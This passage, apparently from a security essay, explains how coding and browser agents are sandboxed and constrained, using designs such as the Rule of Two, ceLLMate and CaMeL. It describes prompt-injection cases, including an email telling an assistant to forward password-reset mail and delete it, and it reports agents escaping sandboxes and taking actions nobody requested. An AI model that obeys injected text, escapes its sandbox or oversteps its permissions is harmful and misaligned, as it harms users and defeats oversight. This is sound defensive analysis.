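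If a malicious statistics package cannot read the researcher's private keys, it might print a message that leads the model to call the harness's file-reading tool on them. If the permission rules allow the call, the harness reads the keys on the package's behalf, making it a confused deputy.

The alternative is to run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which applies the same operating-system controls to an entire process. The file tools, hooks and local MCP servers then have the same limits as the commands. Even if the package takes over the harness, it cannot read files outside the sandbox unless it also breaks the isolation.

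But the harness now shares a sandbox with the code it runs. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, if a user switches off the inner sandbox of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and relies on a development container instead, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the Codex login. The two layouts therefore protect different things:

| Requirement | What she trusts if only commands are sandboxed | What she trusts if the whole harness is sandboxed |
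|---|---|---|
| The package must not read private keys elsewhere on the laptop | The kernel, the sandbox's rules, and the harness with its tools, hooks and MCP servers | The kernel or hypervisor, and the rules on which folders to share |
| The package must not steal the harness's login | The same parts | The package itself, if the login is in the sandbox |
| The package must not send the wage data to a stranger | The kernel, the network rules, the harness with its tools, hooks and MCP servers, and the model's provider | The kernel or hypervisor, the network rules, and the model's provider |

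In both layouts, she also has to trust any program outside the sandbox that later interprets the agent's files.

She can combine the layouts by sandboxing the commands again inside a container, but containers often block the kernel features that the inner sandbox needs. Claude Code has a weaker inner sandbox for such cases.

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) describes how OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, uses a controller on the host to send requests to a small server inside a container, which carries out the agent's actions. This can keep the commands the agent runs from reaching the controller's credentials or directly accessing the host's files. The controller still has to handle whatever the server returns, so its developers face the same problems with data crossing the sandbox boundary as the developers of a browser process.

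### Four restrictions under one name

A product described as a sandbox may restrict some things tightly and leave others open. *Agent Sandbox Architectures*, an essay on the personal website wal.sh, distinguishes restrictions on computation, files, network connections and secrets. Restricting computation means keeping the code inside its process or virtual machine. The other three determine what the code can reach without breaking out.

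Suppose the researcher runs her agent in a virtual machine, and the malicious package never gets past the hypervisor. The restriction on computation holds, but any of the others can still fail:

| Restriction that fails | What she did | What the package can do |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Shared her whole home folder because her data was in several places | Read her tax returns and delete her photographs |
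| Network | Shared only the project folder but left internet access open | Send the wage data to a stranger |
| Secrets | Allowed connections only to the code-hosting service but put her access token in the virtual machine | Use the token to change her other projects there |

A stronger hypervisor would not help in any of these cases. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* similarly warns that an agent's code can access the files, credentials and network available in its environment.

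Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs limits on both files and network connections, because each limit depends on the other. A compromised agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's private keys. If its file access were unrestricted, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access, for example by adding commands to the harness's settings or to a script that runs whenever the user opens a terminal.

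Codex and Claude Code block sandboxed commands from changing certain files even inside the workspace, including the agents' own settings and some version-control files. Claude Code also protects the settings folders of some popular editors. These lists of protected files can have gaps. On Linux, for example, Anthropic's sandbox runtime builds its list when it starts, so the list does not cover a repository that the agent creates later in the session.

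The safest way to handle a credential is to keep it outside the sandbox and have a proxy add it to approved requests. For example, when Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the user's GitHub token. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the proxy checks that the agent is uploading to the right branch before it attaches the token.

OpenAI's cloud version of Codex instead limits when secrets are available. During setup, the environment has network access and any secrets the user has configured. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent has no internet access by default. This protects the secrets from code that first runs after setup. But many packages run code during installation, so a malicious package installed during setup could read the secrets and send them over the network.

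### What current coding agents do

Rombaut read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and recorded how each one isolates the commands it runs:

| Isolation | Agents |
|---|---|
| Docker container | SWE-agent, OpenHands, DARS-Agent, AutoCodeRover, Prometheus |
| Operating-system sandbox | Codex CLI |
| A new process for each command | mini-swe-agent |
| Snapshots that can undo changes to files | Cline |
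| File changes kept in memory | Moatless Tools |
| None | Gemini CLI, Aider, OpenCode |
| Not applicable, because the model never runs commands | Agentless |

Only six of the 13 agents run commands in a container or an operating-system sandbox. The other entries in the table protect much less. mini-swe-agent starts new processes with the user's permissions, so they can still read the user's private keys. Cline's snapshots can restore a deleted file but cannot retrieve data that a program has already sent to someone else.

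The study covers one version of each agent and excludes Claude Code, which has no published source code. It also conflicts with Prasakis, who lists Gemini among the agents with a native sandbox. Rombaut and Prasakis may have looked at different versions, or Rombaut may have recorded only default behavior.

Agents without a sandbox often rely on the user's approval. Aider's user chooses which files it may edit and reviews the changes, while Gemini CLI and OpenCode have rules about which tools need permission. Approval is weaker than isolation when someone approves a command without knowing everything it will do. For example, a researcher might approve the installation of a statistics package without expecting it to search for her credentials. A sandbox limits what a program can do when it runs, even if its name is misleading.

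A second AI model can also approve an agent's actions. In the version of Codex that Rombaut examined, a second model scored the risk of an action from 0 to 100, and Codex blocked anything above 80. OpenAI describes such reviews as optional and applies them only to actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox. The reviewer doesn't check commands that run within the sandbox, so the sandbox still has to contain any that are harmful.

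The documentation for the two leading companies' agents shows how much their default settings differ on a user's own computer:

| | Codex | Claude Code's command sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes | No |
| Where commands can write | The workspace and temporary folders, except protected files | The workspace and a temporary folder, except protected files |
| Network access | Off | No sites allowed at first; the user can approve them |
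| When a command needs more access | Codex asks the user | The model may request to run the command again outside the sandbox |

Even after a user switches on Claude Code's sandbox, commands can read most of the computer by default, including files that contain credentials. If the sandbox cannot start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless the user has chosen a stricter setting, so users may believe they have a sandbox when they don't.

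Some ordinary tools do not work inside the sandbox, so the agent has the option to retry a command outside it. In the standard mode, the user has to approve the retry unless she has already added a rule that allows the command without a prompt. A rule she added to avoid repeated prompts can therefore let a command run outside the sandbox without her noticing. She can turn retries off, and administrators can enforce this for a whole organisation.

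Anthropic considers the command sandbox alone insufficient for unattended work and recommends putting the whole harness inside a boundary. OpenAI's policy for its own staff requires Codex to stay in its sandbox modes and does not give it unrestricted access to outside networks.

### Sandlock: a sandbox for each command

Agents often run many short commands, so a slow sandbox can noticeably delay their work. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox that adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of each command. In the paper's test, a trivial command took about 6 milliseconds with Sandlock and about 44 times as long with Docker. If an agent ran 30 such commands a minute, they would take roughly 0.2 seconds of every minute with Sandlock and 8 seconds with a new Docker container for each command.

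Sandlock uses the kernel to enforce fixed rules, such as which folders a command may read. A supervisor process outside the sandbox handles decisions that depend on what the command does, such as which address it tries to contact. The supervisor copies the address, checks its copy and makes the connection itself, so the command cannot change the address after the check. This adds about 35 microseconds to a small exchange of messages, which is negligible compared with the time an agent spends waiting for a model.

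The supervisor can also tighten the rules as the agent works. Installing the statistics package requires network access, but testing the researcher's program may not, so the supervisor can withdraw that access when the test starts and for the rest of the run. Wang and Zheng caution that recognising a program by its name is not a security boundary, since an attacker can rename it.

Sandlock supports both layouts. The harness can start each command in its own sandbox, or it can restrict itself after it starts. A harness that restricts itself gets only the fixed rules, because the supervisor has to run in a separate process that starts the sandboxed one.

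Sandlock can also divide a task into stages with different permissions. For the researcher, one stage could read the wage data without network access and pass only an estimate to a second stage, which has network access but cannot read the data. As with the censor in Rushby's design, a malicious program in the first stage could still hide some of the data in the estimate, though limiting the estimate's precision would reduce how much it could hide.

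Users have to trust the kernel, the supervisor and the harness. Sandlock has about 7,000 lines of Rust, few enough to review, but the Linux kernel is far larger. Wang and Zheng recommend small virtual machines for running hostile code from many customers. In their effectiveness test, Sandlock correctly allowed or blocked all ten actions. This shows that the basic rules worked, but it is little evidence of how Sandlock would withstand a determined attack. The measurements are preliminary and come from Sandlock's developers.

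### SideKernel: a virtual machine for the whole agent

Prasakis's SideKernel runs the whole agent in a small virtual machine on a Mac. It shares the current folder with the agent but keeps the login credentials for the model server outside the virtual machine, where a proxy adds them to the agent's requests. Keeping the credentials outside avoids the main disadvantage of sandboxing the whole harness, except briefly when a user first logs in from inside the virtual machine.

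Prasakis designed SideKernel to be easy to use, and this required some openings in the boundary. If the agent starts a web server, SideKernel automatically makes it available on the Mac, so a malicious agent could offer a malicious service there. The agent can also change or delete anything in the shared folder. If the agent requests something riskier, such as copying in another file from the Mac, a person must approve it outside the virtual machine.

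Prasakis, who built SideKernel, compared it with other products on 23 capabilities. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 tests, and three other products passed 12. The tests covered practical matters such as sharing files, connecting to local servers and keeping installed packages after a restart. They did not measure speed or resistance to attack, and SideKernel has not had a formal security review.

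### How many people use a sandbox

Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents:

| Use of an isolation environment | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Currently use one | 26 | 38.2% |
| Used one but stopped | 7 | 10.3% |
| Never used one | 35 | 51.5% |

These figures are weak evidence about coding-agent users in general. Prasakis recruited people through his professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and groups at Georgia Tech, and a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity. He expects the share among ordinary users to be much lower. Even a random sample of 68 would have had a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

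It is also unclear from the answers who had a sandbox. Of the 35 people who said they had never used one, seven gave as a reason that their coding agent's built-in sandboxing was sufficient. Counting those seven as sandbox users would raise the share to about 49%. But 59 of the 68 agent users used Claude Code, whose command sandbox is off by default, so some of the seven may not have had sandboxing turned on.

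Of the 35 people not using a sandbox, 21 had never considered one, 11 did not know of a good option and 9 thought the benefit was not worth the effort. Since most had never considered a sandbox, default settings could make a large difference. Among the 33 current and former users, the most common difficulties were setting up the environment again and getting network connections to work, each reported by 8 people. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty.

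### Why an agent is harder to confine than a web page

Chromium's developers know in advance what a renderer needs. A page may contain any script, but the script can use only the functions that the browser offers, so the developers can design and test the boundary around those functions. A coding agent, by contrast, writes programs for tasks that nobody has described beforehand. Wang and Zheng point out that someone has to set a fixed policy before the agent decides what to run. If the policy is too strict, the task fails, and if it is loose enough for every likely task, most programs will have permissions they do not need.

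Agents also need real tools and files. A renderer can upload only the files the user picks, but an agent repairing a program may have to read the whole project, install packages, run a compiler and start a database. Many of these tools are designed to run with the full permissions of an ordinary user.

Site Isolation has no close equivalent inside the agent's model. In all four assistants that Pirch and colleagues tested, the model received data from trusted and untrusted sources in the same text. Sandboxing each tool prevents the tools from accessing one another's memory, but one tool's output can still influence how the model uses another. Dividing the work into stages with separate models, as Sandlock permits, can reduce this problem, but the developer must then decide which information may pass between stages.

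An agent may also respond to a blocked action by trying another way to complete its task. Claude Code reports the refused connection to the model, which can then change the command or request a retry outside the sandbox. This helps with legitimate work, but an agent may also test parts of the boundary that an ordinary program would never reach. Prasakis cites an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which an agent exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to escape its sandbox and the surrounding network, then broke into Hugging Face's systems. One incident does not show how often agents behave this way, but it gives developers a reason to test a sandbox against a program that keeps trying after each refusal, even when the agent's assigned task is not malicious.

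## Authority that sandboxed agents hold over outside accounts

Suppose the researcher's sandbox is perfect. Her agent cannot read anything outside the project folder, and a proxy keeps her passwords out of its reach. She lets it use her mail account to send her estimate to Tom, her co-author. The agent can now send Tom the wrong estimate, or send the wage data to a stranger, without breaking the sandbox. The mail service will accept either message because it arrives with her login. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but does not establish which actions anyone has authorised.

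Bernstein's test shows how hard it is to meet the condition on permitted actions:

| What the agent may do with her mail | What an attacker in control of it could do |
|---|---|
| Read and send anything | Forward her whole inbox to himself, or write to anyone in her name |
| Read anything, but send only to Tom | Send Tom other people's private messages, or a false estimate |
| Read anything, but only save drafts | Write a misleading draft that she might send without reading it closely |
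| Send Tom a fixed notice that the analysis has finished | Send the notice too early, or not at all |

An agent that can only send the fixed notice is close to untrusted code, but it does very little for her. An agent with any of the broader permissions is still trusted code.

### Hardy's compiler

This problem is much older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Its users could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on which language features people used in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory.

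The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output. Because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy could not find a satisfactory check to add to the compiler. The compiler could refuse any file name in SYSX, but the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have good reason to put output there. It could refuse only the billing file, but then someone would have to update the compiler whenever another sensitive file was added to the directory. Hardy concluded that the code had been correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler its licence.

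The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence. It needed the user's authority for the debugging output and the licence for the statistics, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. Hardy therefore called it a confused deputy. Tymshare added a system call that let a program select one of the two, but some applications soon needed more than two, and programs also needed authority to use things other than files.

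Hardy proposed using capabilities, which, as in seL4, both identify an object and carry the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and nothing else in SYSX. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no such capability to pass, even if they knew the file's name. The right to act comes with the request, so the compiler never has to work out whose authority it is using.

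This also takes the compiler out of the trusted computing base for the billing records. An attacker who controlled the original compiler could destroy those records. If the compiler held only the capability for the statistics file, the attacker could falsify the statistics and damage the files that users gave the compiler, but could not access the billing records.

### Instructions hidden in data

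In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into content that a model will process, and the model follows them. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says he named it after SQL injection, in which a database runs part of someone's input as a command. In one of his examples, an attacker sends a user an email addressed to the user's AI assistant, claiming that the user wants it to forward his password-reset messages to another address and then delete them.

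The sender of such an email is in much the same position as the user who overwrote Tymshare's billing file. He has no access to the inbox, but the assistant does. If the assistant follows the instructions in his email, it acts with its own authority, so the mail service receives a valid request.

Hardy's compiler treated the file name only as a name, so a user could choose where the output went but could not change the compiler's task. A model, by contrast, receives the user's request, the email and the developer's instructions as one sequence of text, and Willison says that models cannot reliably weigh instructions by their source. A hostile email can therefore change the whole task.

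This makes capabilities less effective when the model itself holds them. Hardy's programmers could use the statistics capability in one line of code and the user's in another. A model with capabilities for an inbox, an address book and outgoing mail chooses among them after reading everything, so a hostile email can influence the choice. It still helps to give the model fewer capabilities and for less time. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that gives an agent a permission for one subtask and then withdraws it. If the researcher's agent loses access to her mail after sending the estimate, a package it installs later cannot misuse the account.

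Developers often tell the model to ignore instructions from strangers. Pirch and colleagues found that the assistants they studied keep such guidance in text files that only the model enforces, so later text can override it. Other products try to detect hostile text before the model acts on it. Willison considers a 95% detection rate a failing grade in security. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 20 emails has about a 64% chance of at least one success and can improve those odds by learning from the failures.

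### An inbox, a document and the web

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three.

Suppose the researcher's assistant can read her inbox, read her private notes naming the employers in her wage data, and open web pages, but cannot send mail or change anything. It could still send information out by requesting an address on the attacker's website that contains the employers' names.

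| Permission | Private data | Untrusted content | A way out | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | Yes | Yes | No | Distort the assistant's summary of her mail |
| Notes | Yes | No | No | Nothing, if she alone wrote them |
| Web | No | Yes | Yes | Mislead her, or learn what she is researching |
| Inbox and notes | Yes | Yes | No | Distort what the assistant tells her about either |
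| Inbox and web | Yes | Yes | Yes | Steal her mail |
| Notes and web | Yes | Yes | Yes | Steal the employers' names |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | Steal her mail and the employers' names |

Access to the notes is harmless alone, but adding web access exposes everything in them. A user who approves permissions one at a time could easily miss this. Willison argues that MCP makes the mistake more likely because it encourages people to combine tools from different sources. One MCP server for GitHub provided the whole trifecta by itself, since it could read public issues that anyone might have written, read private projects, and publish proposed changes.

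The assistant's answer can also leak private data. If the program that displays the answer loads images from the web, an image's address can carry the data to whoever runs the website. A link can do the same if the user clicks it.

The trifecta describes theft, so it misses some other kinds of harm. An assistant that can read and delete mail but cannot send anything lacks one of the three parts, yet a hostile email could still make it empty the inbox. Willison also advises people who combine their own tools to avoid having all three parts at once, which is hard to do because an ordinary email assistant needs all three to read messages from strangers and reply.

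### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts the trifecta for developers and takes its name from Chromium's Rule of 2. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

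An agent that needs all three properties should act only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Property C includes changing things as well as sending data, so the rule covers the assistant that deletes mail.

Meta applies the rule to an imaginary Email-Bot that an attacker tries to turn against its user with a spam message. The developer can remove property A by letting the bot read mail only from trusted senders. But an attacker may have taken over a trusted sender's account, or a friend may innocently forward a hostile message. The developer can remove B by keeping real mail away from the bot, for instance by running it in a test environment. This prevents the theft of real mail but makes the bot useless for managing an inbox. To remove C, the developer can restrict the bot to trusted recipients or have a person check each draft. But the bot could still send a trusted recipient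 something they should not see, and Meta acknowledges that people may approve warnings without reading them.

An agent's properties can also change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the web, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any hostile text it has read stays in the model's input, so the developer must also remove the agent's ability to change those systems.

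A diagram reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels the overlap between any two properties "Safe", which is too strong. Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and says it does not cover the agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or false information in answers. One of Meta's examples is an agent that changes a company's production systems and reads only vetted material. It follows the rule because it has only two of the properties, but it could still delete a database by mistake, which makes it trusted code by Bernstein's test.

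Chromium's programmers can also remove one of their rule's three properties by rewriting a parser in a memory-safe language. Developers following Meta's rule have no equivalent option, because nobody yet knows how to rebuild a model so that prompt injection cannot affect it. Meta expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

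### Credentials attached outside the sandbox

Another approach is to put the checks in ordinary code outside the model, where engineers can review them. Credential brokering does this for passwords and tokens. *Sandbox security*, which documents Cloudflare's sandboxes, describes a coding agent that downloads a private project using a web address that contains an access token. The version-control program saves that address in a settings file. When the agent runs the project's tests, any package the tests load can read the token.

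A broker, such as the proxy that adds a Claude Code user's GitHub token to approved requests, keeps the token outside the sandbox. A package running in the sandbox therefore cannot copy the token and use it from another computer after the session ends.

The package can still send requests through the broker. If the broker adds the researcher's login to every request for her mail service, an attacker who controls the agent can read and send her mail as easily as if he had the password. The broker would be a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler. Cloudflare also lets developers give sandboxed code a single function that uses the credential outside the sandbox and returns only the result. A function that only saves a draft works like one of Hardy's capabilities, because it gives the agent the right to do one thing.

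The amount of trusted code depends on how the developer writes the broker's rules. A broker that offers one narrow function may need only a few lines of code, while one that tries to tell good emails from bad ones has to interpret language and will make mistakes.

### Checks on web requests

Browser agents operate websites by clicking and typing, often in a browser where the user is already logged in. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) note in *ceLLMate* that such agents have the whole "lethal trifecta" from the start, meaning access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Rules for these agents are also hard to write, because a click at the same point on the screen might open a message on one page and delete one on another.

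Researchers describe an attack on OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, in which a public GitHub issue contained hidden instructions. The agent collected the user's private email address from Hacker News, a discussion site, and sent it to the attacker. Forbidding the agent to open Hacker News directly would not have been enough, because an agent in their experiments reached the site through a search engine.

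ceLLMate instead checks the requests that the browser sends to websites, since actions that change anything on a website end in such a request. A website's developers publish an "agent sitemap" that says what each request means, such as viewing a shopping cart or placing an order. They, or someone else the user trusts, also write a list of possible permissions. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a coffee maker on Amazon for at most $50:

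1. A model that sees only the user's request and the list of permissions chooses the ones the task needs and sets the limit to $50.
2. The user reviews and confirms these choices.
3. The agent starts work, and ceLLMate compares each request with the permissions.
4. When the agent tries to place the order, ceLLMate reads the total from the checkout page and blocks the order if it exceeds $50.

Two orders of $49 would each pass this check, so ceLLMate can also count orders and allow only one.

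Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate under the assumption that an attacker already controlled the agent, the same assumption Chromium's developers make about renderers. They wrote 12 scripts that carried out harmful actions on GitLab, a code-hosting service, such as deleting a project or adding the attacker's login key. ceLLMate had granted permission only to read and write issues, and it blocked all 12 scripts. It slowed a series of page visits by 7% to 15%.

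This is good evidence that ceLLMate enforces its rules, but little evidence about whether the permitted actions are safe, because every script needed a forbidden action. The researchers drew on a set of attacks that also includes some on Reddit, mainly phishing and harassment in comments. They did not test these because posting a comment is a legitimate action and ceLLMate does not check what a comment says.

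ceLLMate also relies on correct sitemaps and permissions. If a sitemap omits or mislabels an action, the user has no more protection than before. The model that chooses the permissions never sees the web pages, so a hostile page cannot influence it, but it can still make mistakes. It chose correctly in at least 94% of tasks in each category. In one failure, the user wanted to add a sofa to a wishlist, and the model chose permission to put items in the shopping cart.

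Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in his survey of 39 papers assumes an honest policy author, and none deals with mistakes in the policies. Such mistakes are common. One project in his survey examined 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found ways around 69.0% to 98.6% of them, depending on the type of bypass. ceLLMate avoids some of this risk by listing what is allowed and refusing access to unrelated websites by default.

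### Tracking where data comes from

A rule about requests cannot tell whether the user or a hostile email prompted the agent to make one. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps track of this. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that it divides the work between a privileged model, which plans, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text. Suppose the researcher asks for a summary of a referee's latest email and wants the summary sent to Tom:

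1. The privileged model sees her request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that finds the email, has it summarised and sends the result to Tom.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The email contains an instruction to forward her whole inbox to a stranger.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it cannot forward anything.
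4. The interpreter records that the summary came from the email. Before sending it, the interpreter checks whether her rules allow Tom to receive data from that source.

The hostile instruction cannot add a step, because the privileged model finished writing the program before anything opened the email, but it can still affect the data. If she had asked CaMeL to send the summary to an address in the email, the attacker could have supplied his own. The rules in step 4 are meant to stop private data from going to someone not allowed to see it. CaMeL calls the records attached to each value "capabilities". As in Hardy's design, the information needed to authorise an action travels with the request, and no model has to judge the request.

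With suitable rules, the quarantined model is outside the trusted computing base when it comes to who receives her mail. The summary's accuracy still depends on that model, since a hostile email can make it write anything. The interpreter, the rules and the privileged model must still be trusted.

CaMeL has no proof that its interpreter tracks data correctly, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found gaps in the tracking. Suppose a program must not reveal whether a bank balance is above some limit. It starts with two flags, A and B, both true and marked public. If the balance is above the limit, the program sets A to false, and the interpreter marks A as secret. Then, if A is still true, the program sets B to false. When the balance is above the limit, the program skips this last step, so B stays true and public. The program can then send a message that depends on B,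 which reveals that the balance is above the limit.

The other gap is a covert channel. When a rule blocks an action, ordinary code outside the interpreter tries again, and the success or failure of each attempt can reveal one bit of a secret. Twenty bits are enough to identify any whole-dollar balance below about a million dollars. An outside attacker does not write the program, so he would need a program that happens to leak in these ways. The gaps matter more if the privileged model is malicious.

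Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose interpreter has a machine-checked proof of how labels spread through a program. The proof cannot rule out an attack that the labels and rules allow. On a set of banking tasks, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together, even if each of them uses it. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a database agent fetched details of job applicants. A coordinating agent had the details summarised, then asked a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the database, and the database agent and the coordinator both handled it safely as data. But the messaging agent treated everything in the coordinator's request, including the planted instruction in the summary, as coming from its user, so it also emailed the details to an outsider. The solution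 was to send instructions and data separately and have the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues made 949 attempts at prompt injection against each of five models working in teams of agents:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
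| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that still succeeded passed from one agent to another, as in the demonstration. None succeeded once the agents sent instructions and data separately.

All 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 failed even without CaMeL, but this doesn't show that better models will make such systems unnecessary. The attacks were fixed, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large competition in which people who adapted their attacks had some success against every leading model tested. Even for fixed attacks, the result is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to 0.4%, or about 40 successes in 10,000 hostile emails.

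Agents complete fewer tasks under CaMeL's protection. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls CaMeL's task performance comparable to that of unprotected agents, but later tests showed larger losses. On 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the privileged model has to plan before it sees any data, so an agent that finds something unexpected can't take another step, as an ordinary agent could, unless its program already provides for it.

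*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a larger loss. In its tests, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw's developers ran the comparison themselves and had to adapt CaMeL to their test setup, so CaMeL's design may not account for the whole difference.

Full protection probably has greater drawbacks than Peters-Gill and colleagues measured, because they tested CaMeL without rules about who may receive which data. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's rule checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. A user may therefore have to choose between an agent that could send data to the wrong person and one that often fails to finish its tasks.

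Planning in advance is especially difficult for agents that operate a whole computer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for such agents averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in earlier tests of CaMeL. A branch is a point where the program's next step depends on what it finds. An attacker who controls what it finds can influence which step comes next without adding any steps to the plan, so a plan with more branches gives the attacker more opportunities to do so.

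Open-ended tasks also cause problems for other kinds of defence. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions. Under attack, the model completed about 80% of tasks in an older test but only 53.4% in a newer one that requires agents to adapt partway through a task. The share of attacks that succeeded was 1.9% in the older test and 9.0% in the newer one.

### Harm within the rules

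None of these designs prevents an agent from doing something harmful that its rules allow. If the researcher lets her agent email Tom, a broker will add her login to a message even if it contains a false estimate. ceLLMate would let the agent send that message from a webmail page, because sending mail is a permitted request. CaMeL would also send it if the false estimate came from a document Tom may read.

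Software outside the model can catch some of these errors when the harm is easy to define. A few lines of code can enforce a spending limit or compare the number in the email with the one in the researcher's results table. No short rule can determine whether a message is fair to a colleague or reveals something told in confidence, so a person has to read it or accept the risk.

Agents can cause such harm without an attacker. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took benign actions that nobody had requested, at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic conditions, and he found that none of the access-control work he surveyed addressed the problem. An agent asked to tidy the researcher's calendar might decline a meeting she meant to attend, and any permission broad enough for the task would probably allow it. She can narrow the permission so that the agent can only suggest changes, or can only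 make changes that she can easily undo.

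## Reachable services: when an allowed connection extends what must be trusted

An agent with no passwords or access to anyone's accounts can still gain capabilities through the machines its sandbox lets it contact. Most coding agents need to contact at least one, because they install packages as they work. Operators usually control these connections with an egress allowlist, which names the network destinations a sandbox may contact. A gateway outside the sandbox drops all other connections.

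An allowlist limits which machines the sandbox can contact directly, but not what those machines will do for it, such as fetching other web pages on request.

### The reach graph

To find out how far a sandbox's influence extends, its operator can draw a graph of machines and services, with an arrow from each one to every other that it can send requests to. The sandbox's reach is everything the arrows lead to from the sandbox. This assumes that an attacker in the sandbox can make each service on the path pass on his requests. Some services do this as part of their normal job, which makes them confused deputies, while others do it only if they have a flaw he can exploit. The assumption is too pessimistic for a well-built service, but it applies Bernstein's test to the network. An operator who rejects it needs evidence that the service will resist the attacker.

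Suppose the researcher's employer runs her sandbox on the office network, along with a package proxy, a server that downloads packages from the internet and keeps copies. The graph has three arrows:

- The sandbox can contact the proxy, and a gateway blocks everything else.
- The proxy can contact the internet to download packages.
- The proxy can contact a database of staff records, because nobody separated the two. The database answers any request from the office network.

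The employer could cut the proxy's link to the internet by having the gateway block it and asking staff to load approved packages themselves. If the sandbox's isolation holds, the employer must also trust these parts:

| Requirement | With all three links | Without the proxy's internet link |
|---|---|---|
| The package must not send the wage data to a stranger | Gateway and proxy | Gateway |
| The package must not read the staff records | Gateway and proxy | Gateway and proxy |

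Cutting the link removes the proxy from the trusted computing base for the wage data, because an attacker who takes over the proxy has nowhere to send the data. It does not protect the staff records; for that, the employer has to cut the proxy's link to the database, which it never needed.

This count is reliable only if the drawing shows every connection. If the database also uploads its backups to the internet and nobody drew that arrow, an attacker could still send the wage data out through the proxy and the database. He would have to subvert both, which is harder, but the employer would unknowingly be relying on at least one of them to stay secure.

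Suppose an attacker has an independent 1% chance of subverting any one service. If escaping requires subverting two in a row, the chance is 0.01%. But if the allowlist contains 31 services with their own internet connections, the chance of escaping through at least one of them is about 27%. Workloft's *Ship's Log* (2026) reports that a small firm found its agents contacting that many hosts. The firm wrote rules to block everything else but left them switched off, because one wrong line could block something the agents needed.

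Links through shared storage are easy to miss. Two sandboxes that can both read from and write to the same service can exchange data through it, even if neither can contact the other directly. The graph should therefore include an arrow between them.

Every cell of the table includes the gateway, so a flaw in it can undo the whole allowlist. In October 2026, the security startup AIR announced that it had found such a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product for running code in isolation. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the flaw, in the product's network filter, could let an agent send data to unapproved destinations.

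### The connections in OpenAI's test environment

In July 2026 AI agents left OpenAI's test environment through a service they had permission to use, then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never meant to release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous security work, so the sandbox had to contain agents that were good at breaking software.

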